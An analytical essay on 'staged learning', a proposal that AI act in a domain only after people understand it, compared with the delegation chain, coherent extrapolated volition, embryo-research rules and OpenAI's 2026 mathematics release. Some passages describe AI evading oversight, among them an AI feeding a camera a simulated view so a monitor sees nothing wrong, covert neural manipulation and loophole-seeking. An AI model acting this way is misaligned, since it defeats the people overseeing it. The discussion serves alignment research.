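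In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a reader called riceissa drew the same distinction, between a human who actually reflects and an AI that predicts what the human would think after reflecting. Riceissa saw a drawback in relying on predictions. People change their minds when they reflect, which is the point of doing it, so an AI that acts on the views someone would hold after reflection is likely to displease that person now. Christiano replied that he meant people's actual preferences, and that what they would say after some ideal process of reflection is only the best available way of capturing them. He accepted that it could fail, for instance if the process made the person selfish, with values opposed to the ones they started with.

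Forecasting is least convincing when people would arrive at the answer by making a decision. Biologists have not yet decided whether to extend the word "alive" to Europa's organisms, and mining the ocean might influence their decision.

### Events that nobody can ask about

The authors say explicitly that important events may be so far beyond human understanding that people cannot even ask about them. An honest AI may attribute such events to chance, as it would the origin of the assembled strawberry.

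The person at the end of the causal chain is what matters. A world is acceptable by the report's standard if people really are safe, even if it is for reasons they can't follow. In one of the report's examples, AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania. People need to know whether the factory is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone, but not how it works or what most of its products do. Christiano would similarly have each delegate check that people are living normally, eating normal food and breathing normal air.

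A reporter could pass this test without mentioning tiny machines in a person's brain, like the one that nudged Bob into saying "seven". Christiano and colleagues don't even require the AI to mention machines that fill someone's neurons and *could* control when they fire, as long as the machines aren't doing much at present.

Suppose that tomorrow's version of *H*₀ has such machines in her head. She has eaten and slept, her friends recognise her, and she remembers her childhood. *H*₀ asks about all of this, gets honest answers and happily chooses her as *H*₁. Over the following months, the machines tip choices that she would make more or less at random, such as which of two appealing books to read first or which old friend to ring. She needs no explanation for these choices that the machines would make false. But a few hundred of them could determine whom she listens to and what she comes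 to believe. The report calls deliberate steering of this kind subtle manipulation, and the hope is that a separate method can deal with it.

"Letting People Learn Before AI Acts" is consistent in allowing the machines, because people already treat the effects of their own neurons' chemistry as chance and don't feel deceived. A reporter that had to mention every cause its listener couldn't understand would never finish describing even ordinary events.

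Staged learning would prevent a person's own AI from putting the machines in neurons. Neurons full of machinery are a new domain, so the AI would have to stay out until people knew enough to ask what the machines could do. The rule would not protect people from somebody else's machines, because it restrains only the AIs that follow it.

### When small errors accumulate

The delegation chain resembles a proof by induction. *H*₀ is a good judge, and a good judge picks another good judge, so every later delegate is a good judge too. The chain is less reliable than a proof because people will sometimes choose the wrong person to trust.

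Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that every day there is an independent 0.1 per cent chance that the chain passes to somebody whose judgement has gone astray, and that it never recovers. The chance that it is still on course after ten years is:

0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.026

Only about 2.6 per cent of such chains survive the decade, and half fail within two years. Year-long links, as in Christiano's version, wouldn't help if the daily risk of failure stayed the same, since about 31 per cent of them would fail.

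Now suppose that a chain that has gone astray has a 2 per cent chance each day of returning to its course. If *p* is the proportion of chains on course, this proportion settles down when as many chains leave each day as return:

0.001 × *p* = 0.02 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.02 / 0.021 ≈ 0.95

About 95 per cent of chains are on course at any time, although the errors are as frequent as before. A typical chain goes astray three or four times in ten years and takes about 50 days to recover.

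These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate. The result also depends heavily on whether people can undo every error. If one error in ten is permanent, about 30 per cent of chains are lost for good after ten years and more than 80 per cent after fifty. People who wanted to improve a chain would therefore do better to focus on avoiding irreversible mistakes than on making every choice perfect.

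A delegate whose judgement has gone astray uses that same judgement to choose her successor, so recovery usually has to begin with something outside her, such as a friend who disagrees or an experiment that gives the wrong result. This may fail if the same cause affects everyone. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slight change in the air that does no obvious harm but slowly leads people's judgement astray. By the time there are consequences, they are too subtle for an observer from an earlier year to recognise as a fault, and the delegate's friends have been affected too. They suggest keeping people in conditions close to those they are adapted to, and changing those conditions slowly. Reliance on a single AI for advice could produce shared errors in the same way, and the assumption that errors are independent would then be badly wrong.

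The formula can also give delegates a reason to hide what they learn. People who discover a mistake ordinarily try to repair it, but the AI in the delegation chain is still choosing among possible futures, so it can respond to a predicted complaint by choosing a future in which nobody makes the mistake. This is useful when a delegate finds, say, that the AI has no way of getting her food for the night. But a delegate who has grown wiser may realise that something in her distant past was bad, and that if she reports it, the AI will choose a future in which she never exists. Christiano acknowledged in discussion that she might prefer to keep quiet, and said he didn't see a clear way to handle this.

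Christiano and colleagues answer the general worry about errors by arguing that ordinary life involves the same risk. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions in old age relies on a long series of earlier selves, each passing the task to the next. An AI that acts on people's preferences doesn't create this reliance, and people can still be as cautious about change as they were before. If future people can't work out what to do, with all the tools they might build and generations in which to grow, the authors see no real hope of finding a solution another way.

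This is a fair reply to someone who rejects the chain because it might fail, since the alternatives might fail in the same way. But it doesn't show that the risk is equally large. Ordinary lives usually change slowly, among people who make different mistakes, whereas powerful AI could change people's surroundings faster than anyone has ever had to adapt. A person who goes astray today also rarely has much power, while *H*ₙ would direct everything the AI had gathered on her behalf. Christiano himself has said that working out how to become people worth deferring to is hard even without worries about AI, and that he isn't very confident that humans will do it well.

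It also isn't always clear what it means for a chain to go astray. How Europa's organisms work is a fact that later people can get right or wrong. But if they have to decide whether "alive" covers the organisms, two chains could start from the same woman and end in opposite decisions without anyone making an error. Comparing their final answers wouldn't show which chain to trust.

### Learning by proxy and learning in public

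An older and more ambitious form of forecasting comes from Yudkowsky (2004), who proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the first powerful AI should carry out what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that knows this can infer that Fred would want box B if he had the facts, so his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. For harder questions, the AI would start from a model of Fred's mind and work out what he would want after years of learning and growing up alongside other people. According to the reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, the AI would do this for humanity as a whole, and the wishes that converged would determine its goals.

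In this scheme, the AI learns on behalf of people who may never do so themselves. It also acts immediately wherever the extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Where humanity's course isn't predictable, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the results are too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky also considers the *distance* between a person's present wishes and the extrapolated ones. If the distance is short, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained the result, but if it is long, he would find the result incomprehensible. As the distance grows, the AI may do less to bring something about, although it may still act to prevent what people would later regret. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that far-future people will value cheesecake enormously for reasons that nobody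 today can grasp. This may not justify filling present lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The delegation chain has no such discount. Each step is short, but thousands of them may lead to somebody whom *H*₀ couldn't understand at all, and the formula still gives that person's opinion full weight. Yudkowsky's caution would be a sensible addition. With it, an AI could decide against mining Europa because it predicts that later people would object, but it wouldn't start mining just because it predicts that they would approve.

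In the *long reflection*, people do the learning. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It could then take as long as it needed to work out which kind of future is best before trying to bring one about. Other projects would continue, and many people might take only a passing interest in the reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it would be worth spending many centuries on such questions before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. He doubts that a complete long reflection will happen, but treats it as an ideal to approach.

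| Proposal | Who does the learning | What AI does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chain | Real people over time, though the AI predicts their verdicts in advance | Protects them and gathers influence, by methods they may not understand |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The AI, by working out what people would want if they had learned more | Acts where the predicted wishes agree, and more readily to prevent than to promote |
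| Long reflection | Humanity, by open debate | Has no special role in the plan, but irreversible steps wait |
| Staged learning | Real people, one domain at a time | Acts only where the questions people care about have answers |

The long reflection needs almost everyone to hold back, since a single group that colonized the stars early could decide for everyone else. Christiano and colleagues designed the delegation chain for a world where nobody can count on such restraint, and they mainly want to keep cautious people from becoming irrelevant. Staged learning needs similar restraint from others, but it doesn't make every domain wait for a single answer about the best future. People might take a few years to settle a question about a flu virus, and an AI could act on the answer before anyone had decided what to do about Europa.

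## Deciding when people have learned enough

Somebody has to decide when those few years are up, so staged learning needs a *readiness test*, a criterion people use to judge whether they understand a domain well enough for AI to act in it. Christiano and colleagues did not need one, because their AI is allowed to work in domains that nobody understands as long as people stay safe.

A perfect test would pass a domain only if, in every state the AI might bring about there, all admissible precisifications of people's questions gave the same answer. Nobody could check this directly, because there are too many states and precisifications to list. People have to rely on indirect signs, and each sign can appear before they have learned enough.

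### Four candidate tests

One sign that people have learned enough is that those who have studied the domain agree about it. But they may agree because they had the same teachers. Around 1970, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia much more often than British ones. Robert Kendell and colleagues showed films of the same patients to psychiatrists in both countries, and reported in 1971 that for some patients most of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia and hardly any of the British did. If only Americans had been tested, "Is this patient schizophrenic?" would have seemed to have a fairly clear answer. Testing people who were taught differently would catch this, but there may be no such people if everyone learned about the domain from the same AI.

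People could also check whether their answers stay the same as they learn more. Mark Wilson's islanders would pass this test whether they began by calling the aircraft a bird or a house, because nothing they later learned about engines or fuel would have to change their minds. But their answer would be stable only because of the order in which the lessons came. Teaching several groups the same material in different orders would reveal this. It wouldn't help with lessons that nobody yet knows how to give, which is why belief in absolute simultaneity survived two centuries of progress in physics.

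Shared schooling is less likely to produce successful predictions. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of there. The Newtonian concept of mass could hardly have had a more successful test, but planets move too slowly for such a test to show that "mass" covered two quantities.

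Someone can also arrange for predictions to come true. A commenter in ARC's discussion thread proposed measuring how far each state in an AI's model is from the states people know, by comparing what the AI and the people would expect to observe, and attaching a warning to states far from any familiar one. Another participant described an AI that had connected the camera to a box simulating the people's own model of the world. The screen would then show what they expect, so the distance would be zero. The commenter doubted that an AI would seek out such a state, since it brings no more reward than one in which all is well. But building the box may be much easier than achieving a difficult goal in the real world.

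The remaining candidate is to search hard for a case on which informed people disagree. ARC's research works similarly. A "builder" proposes a training method, a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails, and they repeat this until the breaker runs out of ideas. Christiano and colleagues think a method with no clear failures may be good enough for deploying AI.

Searching for cases that divide people is the test closest to the definition of determinacy. If people know all the relevant facts, use their words competently and still disagree about a case, that is strong evidence that two admissible precisifications give different answers. Finding no such case is much weaker evidence that they all agree, because people may fail to imagine the case that would divide them. For example, doctors in 1900 looking for a patient who would divide them over the meaning of death would have had to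 imagine the ventilator.

Suppose that the searchers examine 3,000 randomly chosen cases and agree about all of them. If one case in a thousand were divisive, the chance of missing every one would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So they can be fairly confident that divisive cases are rarer than that. But an AI that compares a million plans might still come across hundreds of divisive ones, and it doesn't choose at random. If divisive plans also tend to score well, the AI will pick one. Using a second AI to look for divisive cases would help, as long as it searches at least as hard as the AI making the plans.

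In any of these tests, someone must describe the new states to people in words they understand, and that may require the missing translation between AI and human concepts.

The tests fail for different reasons, so people should use all four and treat failure on any one as a reason to wait. Passing all four would justify letting AI go a little further into the domain, with another round of tests before the next step.

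### Who has to learn

Requiring everyone to learn would give each person a say in changes to the world they share. It would also limit progress to the pace of the slowest learner, and anyone could block a change by declining to study. Doctors still could not use vaccines under this rule, because few people today could explain how vaccines work.

A weaker requirement is that only those affected must learn, much as doctors explain an operation to the patient and not to the whole town. This works if people know who is affected. An altered flu virus that spreads by itself affects everybody. The organisms in Europa's ocean may have the most at stake, but they can't be taught, and people are still trying to find out whether they have any interests.

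Most people already leave a great deal of understanding to experts, such as how to tell an elm from a beech. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. In his example, many people buy and wear gold without being able to tell it from a good imitation, and they consult an expert when it matters. With this division of labour, a few virologists could learn enough about a new virus for everybody's questions about it to have answers.

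Relying on experts is much faster, but it leaves everyone else unable to check the result. A small group is also easier for an employer or an AI to pressure or mislead. And experts have less authority when people have to decide an answer instead of discovering it. A jeweller can correct a customer who thinks a brass ring is gold, because gold and brass were different before anyone named them. A biologist can describe how Europa's organisms live, but has no special right to decide whether "alive" should cover them. Experts could therefore establish the facts, while a broader group learns enough to make any decisions that remain.

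### Learning without acting

People usually learn about a domain by acting in it, as chemists do when they mix things and surgeons do when they operate. Staged learning requires AI to wait until people have learned about a domain before acting in it. If people can learn about that domain only from what AI does there, neither the learning nor the action can begin.

The policy restrains AI and leaves people free to experiment, which is enough in some domains. People who believed in miasma could have built microscopes and grown bacteria without AI. But if only an AI can assemble a strawberry from atoms, nobody can study one while the policy restrains it. Some experiments are also dangerous even when people perform them.

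Contained trials partly solve this problem. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most experiments on combining DNA from different species could go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) takes a similar approach to animals that contain human cells. It requires scientists who put human stem cells into animal embryos to proceed in steps, stopping at set points to check how far the human cells have spread before they let a pregnancy run to term. When researchers put human cells into the brains of animals after birth, best practice is to record how normal animals behave, start with small pilot studies and keep watching for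 changes.

A trial is still an action, so the strict rule would have to allow for trials. One way is to require that questions about containment have determinate answers, even if questions about what is contained don't yet. People may not know whether the thing in the dish is alive, but an honest AI must be able to answer "Can it get out?" and "Can we destroy it?"

Contained trials are least useful for things that copy themselves, since a single escape may be permanent. They also fail when the effects appear only once nearly everyone is involved. For example, a trial of AI companions with a hundred children would not show what a generation raised by them would be like. And if the thing being tested might be able to suffer, containment does not protect it, even though it is the one most at risk.

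Simulation lets people study a question without acting on the world. It works well when people know the underlying laws and want to work out what follows from them, as when engineers test a bridge design on a computer. When the laws are unknown, a simulation can only reflect what its makers assumed. If an AI supplies the assumptions, people need to understand its model before they can learn from it. A detailed enough simulation of a mind might also be a mind, and running it would then be an action in the domain people were trying to stay out of.

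Studying natural cases is safer, where they exist. People wondering about a virus that spreads and confers immunity could study dairy workers who caught cowpox and then seemed to escape smallpox. Climate scientists learned something about the effects of deliberately putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the Earth by about half a degree. But there is no natural case of a strawberry being assembled from loose atoms, and human concepts are least likely to settle questions in domains that exist only because somebody built something new.

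An AI could also explain the domain, but that would not always be enough. Although how well AI teaches is an empirical question, even a perfect teacher could not report an answer that people have yet to decide. Explanation also helps little when understanding depends on experience, as it does for knowing what it would be like to live with a new kind of sense organ.

### The fourteen-day rule

Embryo research has faced the same dilemma for decades. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended letting scientists study human embryos outside the body, but only for a short time. Parliament put this into law in 1990. Research must stop 14 days after fertilisation or when the *primitive streak* appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. After about this stage, an embryo can no longer split into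 twins.

The committee did not have to settle whether an embryo is a person. In a speech 40 years later, Peter Thompson, chief executive of Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), said Warnock thought that an embryo deserved more protection than other human cells because it could become a person (*HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*). The 14-day limit turns that view into a rule that a laboratory can check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) recounts that Warnock said "everyone can count up to 14". She accepted that the exact number was a choice, although her committee had not picked it at random.

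For about 25 years the limit barely affected researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. Now, according to a June 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, laboratories are destroying embryos on day 14 because of the law, even though the embryos could survive longer. ISSCR's guidelines still describe culture past that point as technically impossible, but that passage is out of date, because ISSCR (2025) revised only the material on embryo models and left the rest as it was in 2021.

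Late in 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Researchers would have to apply case by case, justify each extra day and keep embryos no longer than their question required. Parliament would have to change the law, as PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* notes. The primitive streak appears at about two weeks, so it could no longer be a stopping point.

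Some opponents argued that scientists should first learn more from the period they can already study. Staged learning would recommend something close to this, but learning everything about one stage doesn't necessarily prepare people for the next. Thompson reported that the HFEA agreed there was more to learn before day 14 but didn't think researchers had to learn all of it first, because they would learn different things from later embryos. Some early pregnancy problems and congenital diseases begin in the weeks after day 14. Preserved embryos from miscarriages and operations are natural cases, but they show only separate moments, not the process that connects them.

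The Netherlands has relaxed a different restriction. Dutch scientists could previously study only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were too developed to show what happens immediately after fertilisation. According to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026), the Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let them create embryos for research. The law keeps the 14-day limit and forbids implanting these embryos. France may change its rules next, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, asks what the coming revision of its bioethics law could mean for this research.

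ISSCR does not set a new limit, but it would allow research past 14 days where local law permits it, a specialist committee finds it justified and there is "broad public support". The last condition is an agreement test applied to the public, and Britain's experience shows how much the result depends on who is consulted. Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes an exercise in which 70 people, broadly reflective of the population, spent 15 hours on activities that included meeting scientists, ethicists and people with experience of fertility treatment. Most of them favoured extending or changing the rule. But Right To Life UK, a campaign group, points to overwhelming opposition among those who responded to the HFEA's consultation and accuses the regulator of ignoring them.

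The two results are compatible. People who answer a public consultation choose to take part and often have strong views already, whereas the 70 had lessons before giving their views. But those lessons were part of a programme for research on human development, whose scientists stood to gain from a longer limit. The group's agreement is evidence of what people think after that course, and a different course might have produced a different result.

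The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has stated no preference about the outcome. It has run its own larger exercise, with a summit of more than 100 people and conversations in communities that medical research often leaves out. The Council's *Public dialogue* also presents nine fictional audio scenes set under three possible approaches to the rule. In one, a doctor and her niece discuss research into recurrent miscarriage. In another, a Christian father and daughter disagree about embryo research. The scenes are a modest simulation that lets people consider living under a new rule before anyone adopts it.

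### "Is this an embryo?"

Scientists can now grow *stem-cell-based embryo models*, clusters of human cells that form without an egg or sperm but organise themselves much as an early embryo does. Fertilisation, the characteristic structure and the potential to become a baby used to go together nearly always, so nobody had to ask what makes something an embryo. A model isn't an embryo if being one depends on fertilisation, but the most complete models may be embryos if it depends on structure. Nobody knows whether any of them could become a baby.

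The obvious way to find out would be to place a human embryo model in a womb, but the ISSCR prohibits this for any purpose, along with growing a model to viability in an artificial system. Animal studies provide some evidence. In 2023, Chinese researchers transferred models made from monkey stem cells into eight monkeys, and three showed early signs of pregnancy that soon ended. The same year, Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed that if animal models could grow into live, fertile animals, regulators should take this as a sign that human models may deserve the same protection as embryos. This readiness test uses animal models in place of human ones, so it could give a false pass if the two develop differently.

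The ISSCR no longer sorts embryo models by how complete they look. Its 2021 guidelines were stricter on models that included the tissues supporting an embryo than on those that didn't. Since August 2025, every three-dimensional model with an organised structure has needed specialist review, even if it lacks the cells that would form a placenta. Researchers must explain why a simpler model wouldn't do and propose a time limit. They can ask for more time only if they have kept the committee informed, and the time can never be unlimited.

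National law is less settled. Thompson called the definition of an embryo in British law "vague and now arguably inadequate". According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, embryo models fall outside the existing framework, and British scientists follow a voluntary code published in 2024. Australia interprets its law as counting models as embryos, which has effectively halted research on them there. Classing models as embryos therefore stops work that might help to explain miscarriage, but excluding them leaves little legal oversight.

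The council recommends neither. It wants Parliament to give the models a category of their own and ban anyone from implanting them for reproduction. Parliament would also create a *regulatory sandbox*, where regulators could try out different forms of oversight before writing them into law. This replaces "is this an embryo?" with questions about what people wanted to protect in embryos. The council is concerned, for example, that future models might feel pain. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework by Naomi Moris and colleagues that also bears on which features should matter.

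The guidelines come closest to staged learning in a separate list of activities that ISSCR forbids for now. For instance, nobody may use eggs or sperm grown from stem cells to conceive a child until people have resolved the safety and ethical issues. ISSCR doesn't say how to tell when those issues are resolved. Preparing for a domain can also be wasted effort. Parliament spent time in 2008 on embryos that combined human and animal material, and Thompson now counts them among the scientific dead ends.

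### Why AI would be harder to limit

The 14-day rule has lasted for more than 35 years, although people have not agreed on what an embryo is. It lasted because it limited action in terms that nobody disputed and left room for research before the limit. But it also kept scientists from some of the evidence that could help people revise it. Legislators have had no test for when people know enough to change the rule, and have relied on argument and narrow votes.

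Regulators can extend the limit on embryo research a few days at a time because embryos develop along a single path at a known pace. Most domains that AI might enter have no such order. Two designs for an artificial mind may differ in many ways without either being further along, so people couldn't assume that permitting one had prepared them for the other.

Embryologists also work in a small number of laboratories that regulators can inspect, and they can end an experiment by destroying the embryo. An AI might work in many places at once, using methods that its inspectors don't understand. Switching off the AI may not stop something it has already released into the world.

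Scientists who built embryo models to study development created something the 1990 law had not provided for. A powerful AI told to get the best results a rule allows would search for such gaps, even if it had no wish to evade the rule's purpose. It could find new ones much faster than committees could close them.

Staged learning handles this better than a list of prohibitions, because anything that existing concepts don't clearly cover stays closed until people decide to open it. But this default greatly restricts research. It would have closed embryo models from the start, including simple ones that nobody thinks could suffer or become a baby, and researchers would have had to justify opening the domain before they had made anything to study.

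## How fast people acquire new concepts

How long staged learning delays AI's actions depends on how fast people learn. Nobody has measured how long people take to acquire concepts that can settle a new domain's questions. Psychologists and economists have measured related things in individual learners, over scientists' careers and across whole fields, but nearly all of their evidence comes from people who learned without AI.

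### Learners

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. If an experimenter asks such a child for one toy, she may hand over one, but if he asks for two or three, she grabs a handful. Some months later she gets two right, then three, and eventually she realises that counting works for any number she can count to. Karen Wynn followed two- and three-year-olds for seven months in *Children's Acquisition of the Number Words and the Counting System* (1992) and found that children understand very early that each number word stands for a particular number, but need about a year to work out how counting shows which number a word stands for.

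The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that these children are building a concept they previously could not express. Infants can keep track of about three objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability gives them the idea of exactly seven. On Carey's account, children first learn the number words as a nearly meaningless list, then use the order of the list to give the words meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that nobody can learn a concept this way, because a learner can't guess what a word means without already being able to think of that meaning. If he is right, the children are finding a use for a concept they already had, though doing so still takes them about a year.

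Adults can also be slow to acquire new concepts. Richard Hake's *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods* (1998) compared test results for 6,542 students in 62 introductory physics courses at American schools, colleges and universities. Most of the students took the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that requires almost no calculation. In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and students must say which exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal, but many students who can recite Newton's third law choose the truck.

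Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class made between the start and end of the course:

gain = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

The average gain was 0.23 in the 14 courses that used traditional lectures and 0.48 in the 48 courses where students regularly worked through problems and discussed them. A class that began at 45 per cent would finish at about 58 per cent after the average lecture course and 71 per cent after the average interactive one. The test's designers regarded a score of 85 per cent as showing that a student reliably thinks in Newtonian terms. Hake relied on teachers to send him their results, and teachers with good results were probably more willing to do so, so gains in the typical course are likely to be lower than these figures suggest.

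The toy task and the physics test come close to measuring concepts, because a child or student can know all the right words and still fail them. But the learners in both studies were surrounded by people who already had the concept and could correct them. The first learners in a domain that nobody understands would have no such help unless an AI could provide it.

### Careers and fields

The economist Benjamin Jones studies what he calls the *burden of knowledge*. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he used the dates of famous work by Nobel laureates and other great inventors to estimate how productive they were at each age, adjusting for the aging of the whole population. Over the twentieth century, the age at which they began making major contributions rose by about eight years, from roughly 23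 to 31. Jones had found a similar trend among ordinary American inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and they came to work in larger teams and change fields less often.

We can learn less about concepts from these figures than from the physics test, because a longer training also includes facts, laboratory skills and the requirements of longer degrees. New concepts can even shorten training. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), Jones and Bruce Weinberg examined 525 Nobel Prizes and found that the share of physics winners who had done their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at about 31 per cent in the early 1920s, when quantum mechanics was taking shape, and later fell. One explanation is that young physicists could work on quantum mechanics without first mastering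 everything their teachers knew.

Fields can also be slow to take up ideas that somebody already has. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leading figures lived on. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the area, while other researchers published about 8 per cent more on average. Within about five years, the other researchers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

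Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and citations, which don't show how often the newcomers brought new concepts instead of new results. But their finding that outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a living leader suggests that training more people would not always help a field learn faster. The dispute over brain death is a more direct measure, though only of one case. Nine years passed between the first description of *coma dépassé* and the Harvard committee's proposal, and another thirteen before the American model law.

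### What OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a then-unreleased AI model, with results on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part of the variable is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously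 ruled out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip, and these slivers narrow further up. A 199-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that there are no zeros above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At release, 127 of the 372 problems, or about a third, had a Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted manuscripts instead and found that 162 of the 722, or 22 per cent, had a checked main result. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share of problems at 42 per cent. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, which may explain the increase.

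Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the unchecked manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that the error had spread, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. The fourteen revisions are not alarming in themselves, because new mathematics often needs repairs. But a claimed answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

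Finding the important results also takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory, and considered seven relevant. He found only one with a formal check. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just reading the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

By late November, mathematicians disagreed more about the writing than about whether most of the results would hold up. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, though some might contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript about one of his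 favourite problems. But Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the beginning of a new era.

### Why a checked proof is not an understood one

Before Lean can check a proof, somebody must write the theorem as a formal statement. Lean then confirms that each step of the proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If the statement leaves out a condition or defines a term too narrowly, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. They thought there was little room for such a mistake in the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

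The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone who worked through the paper would be studying a proof that Lean had not checked.

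A mathematician may know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Understanding the proof includes knowing which steps are essential, whether the method would work on a similar problem and what would go wrong if an assumption changed. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston recalled the controversy over the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. He thought the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted a proof that people could understand, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

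Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, raised a similar concern in an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They warned that AI companies that test their models on open problems may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians have signed the letter. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the October release called publication a first step towards human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

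Checking proofs is becoming much faster. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November, the company said it could do the same in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes. Another company, Axiom Math, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. AI may soon be able to check nearly everything it proves, and mathematicians would then have more results they can trust but no more time to learn from them.

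This problem is less serious for staged learning than it may appear. Mathematicians could already state most of the 372 questions exactly, so those questions already had answers, even though nobody knew them. Anyone who trusts the Lean proof can use the result about the zeta function without reading 199 pages. The zeta manuscript may require few new concepts, because its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because its terms are exact and a computer can check the answers. If an AI gave biologists 372 new kinds of organism, they would have many more questions that nobody yet knew how to ask.

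### A model of the backlog

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates what happens if AI opens domains faster than people can learn about them. Here, a domain is open once AI *could* act in it, whether or not people allow it to. Suppose that AI opens 4 domains in the first year and twice as many each following year, while people master 2 a year. After *n* years:

domains opened = 4 × (2ⁿ − 1)

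domains understood = 2*n*

| Year | Newly opened | Opened so far | Understood so far | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 28 | 6 | 22 |
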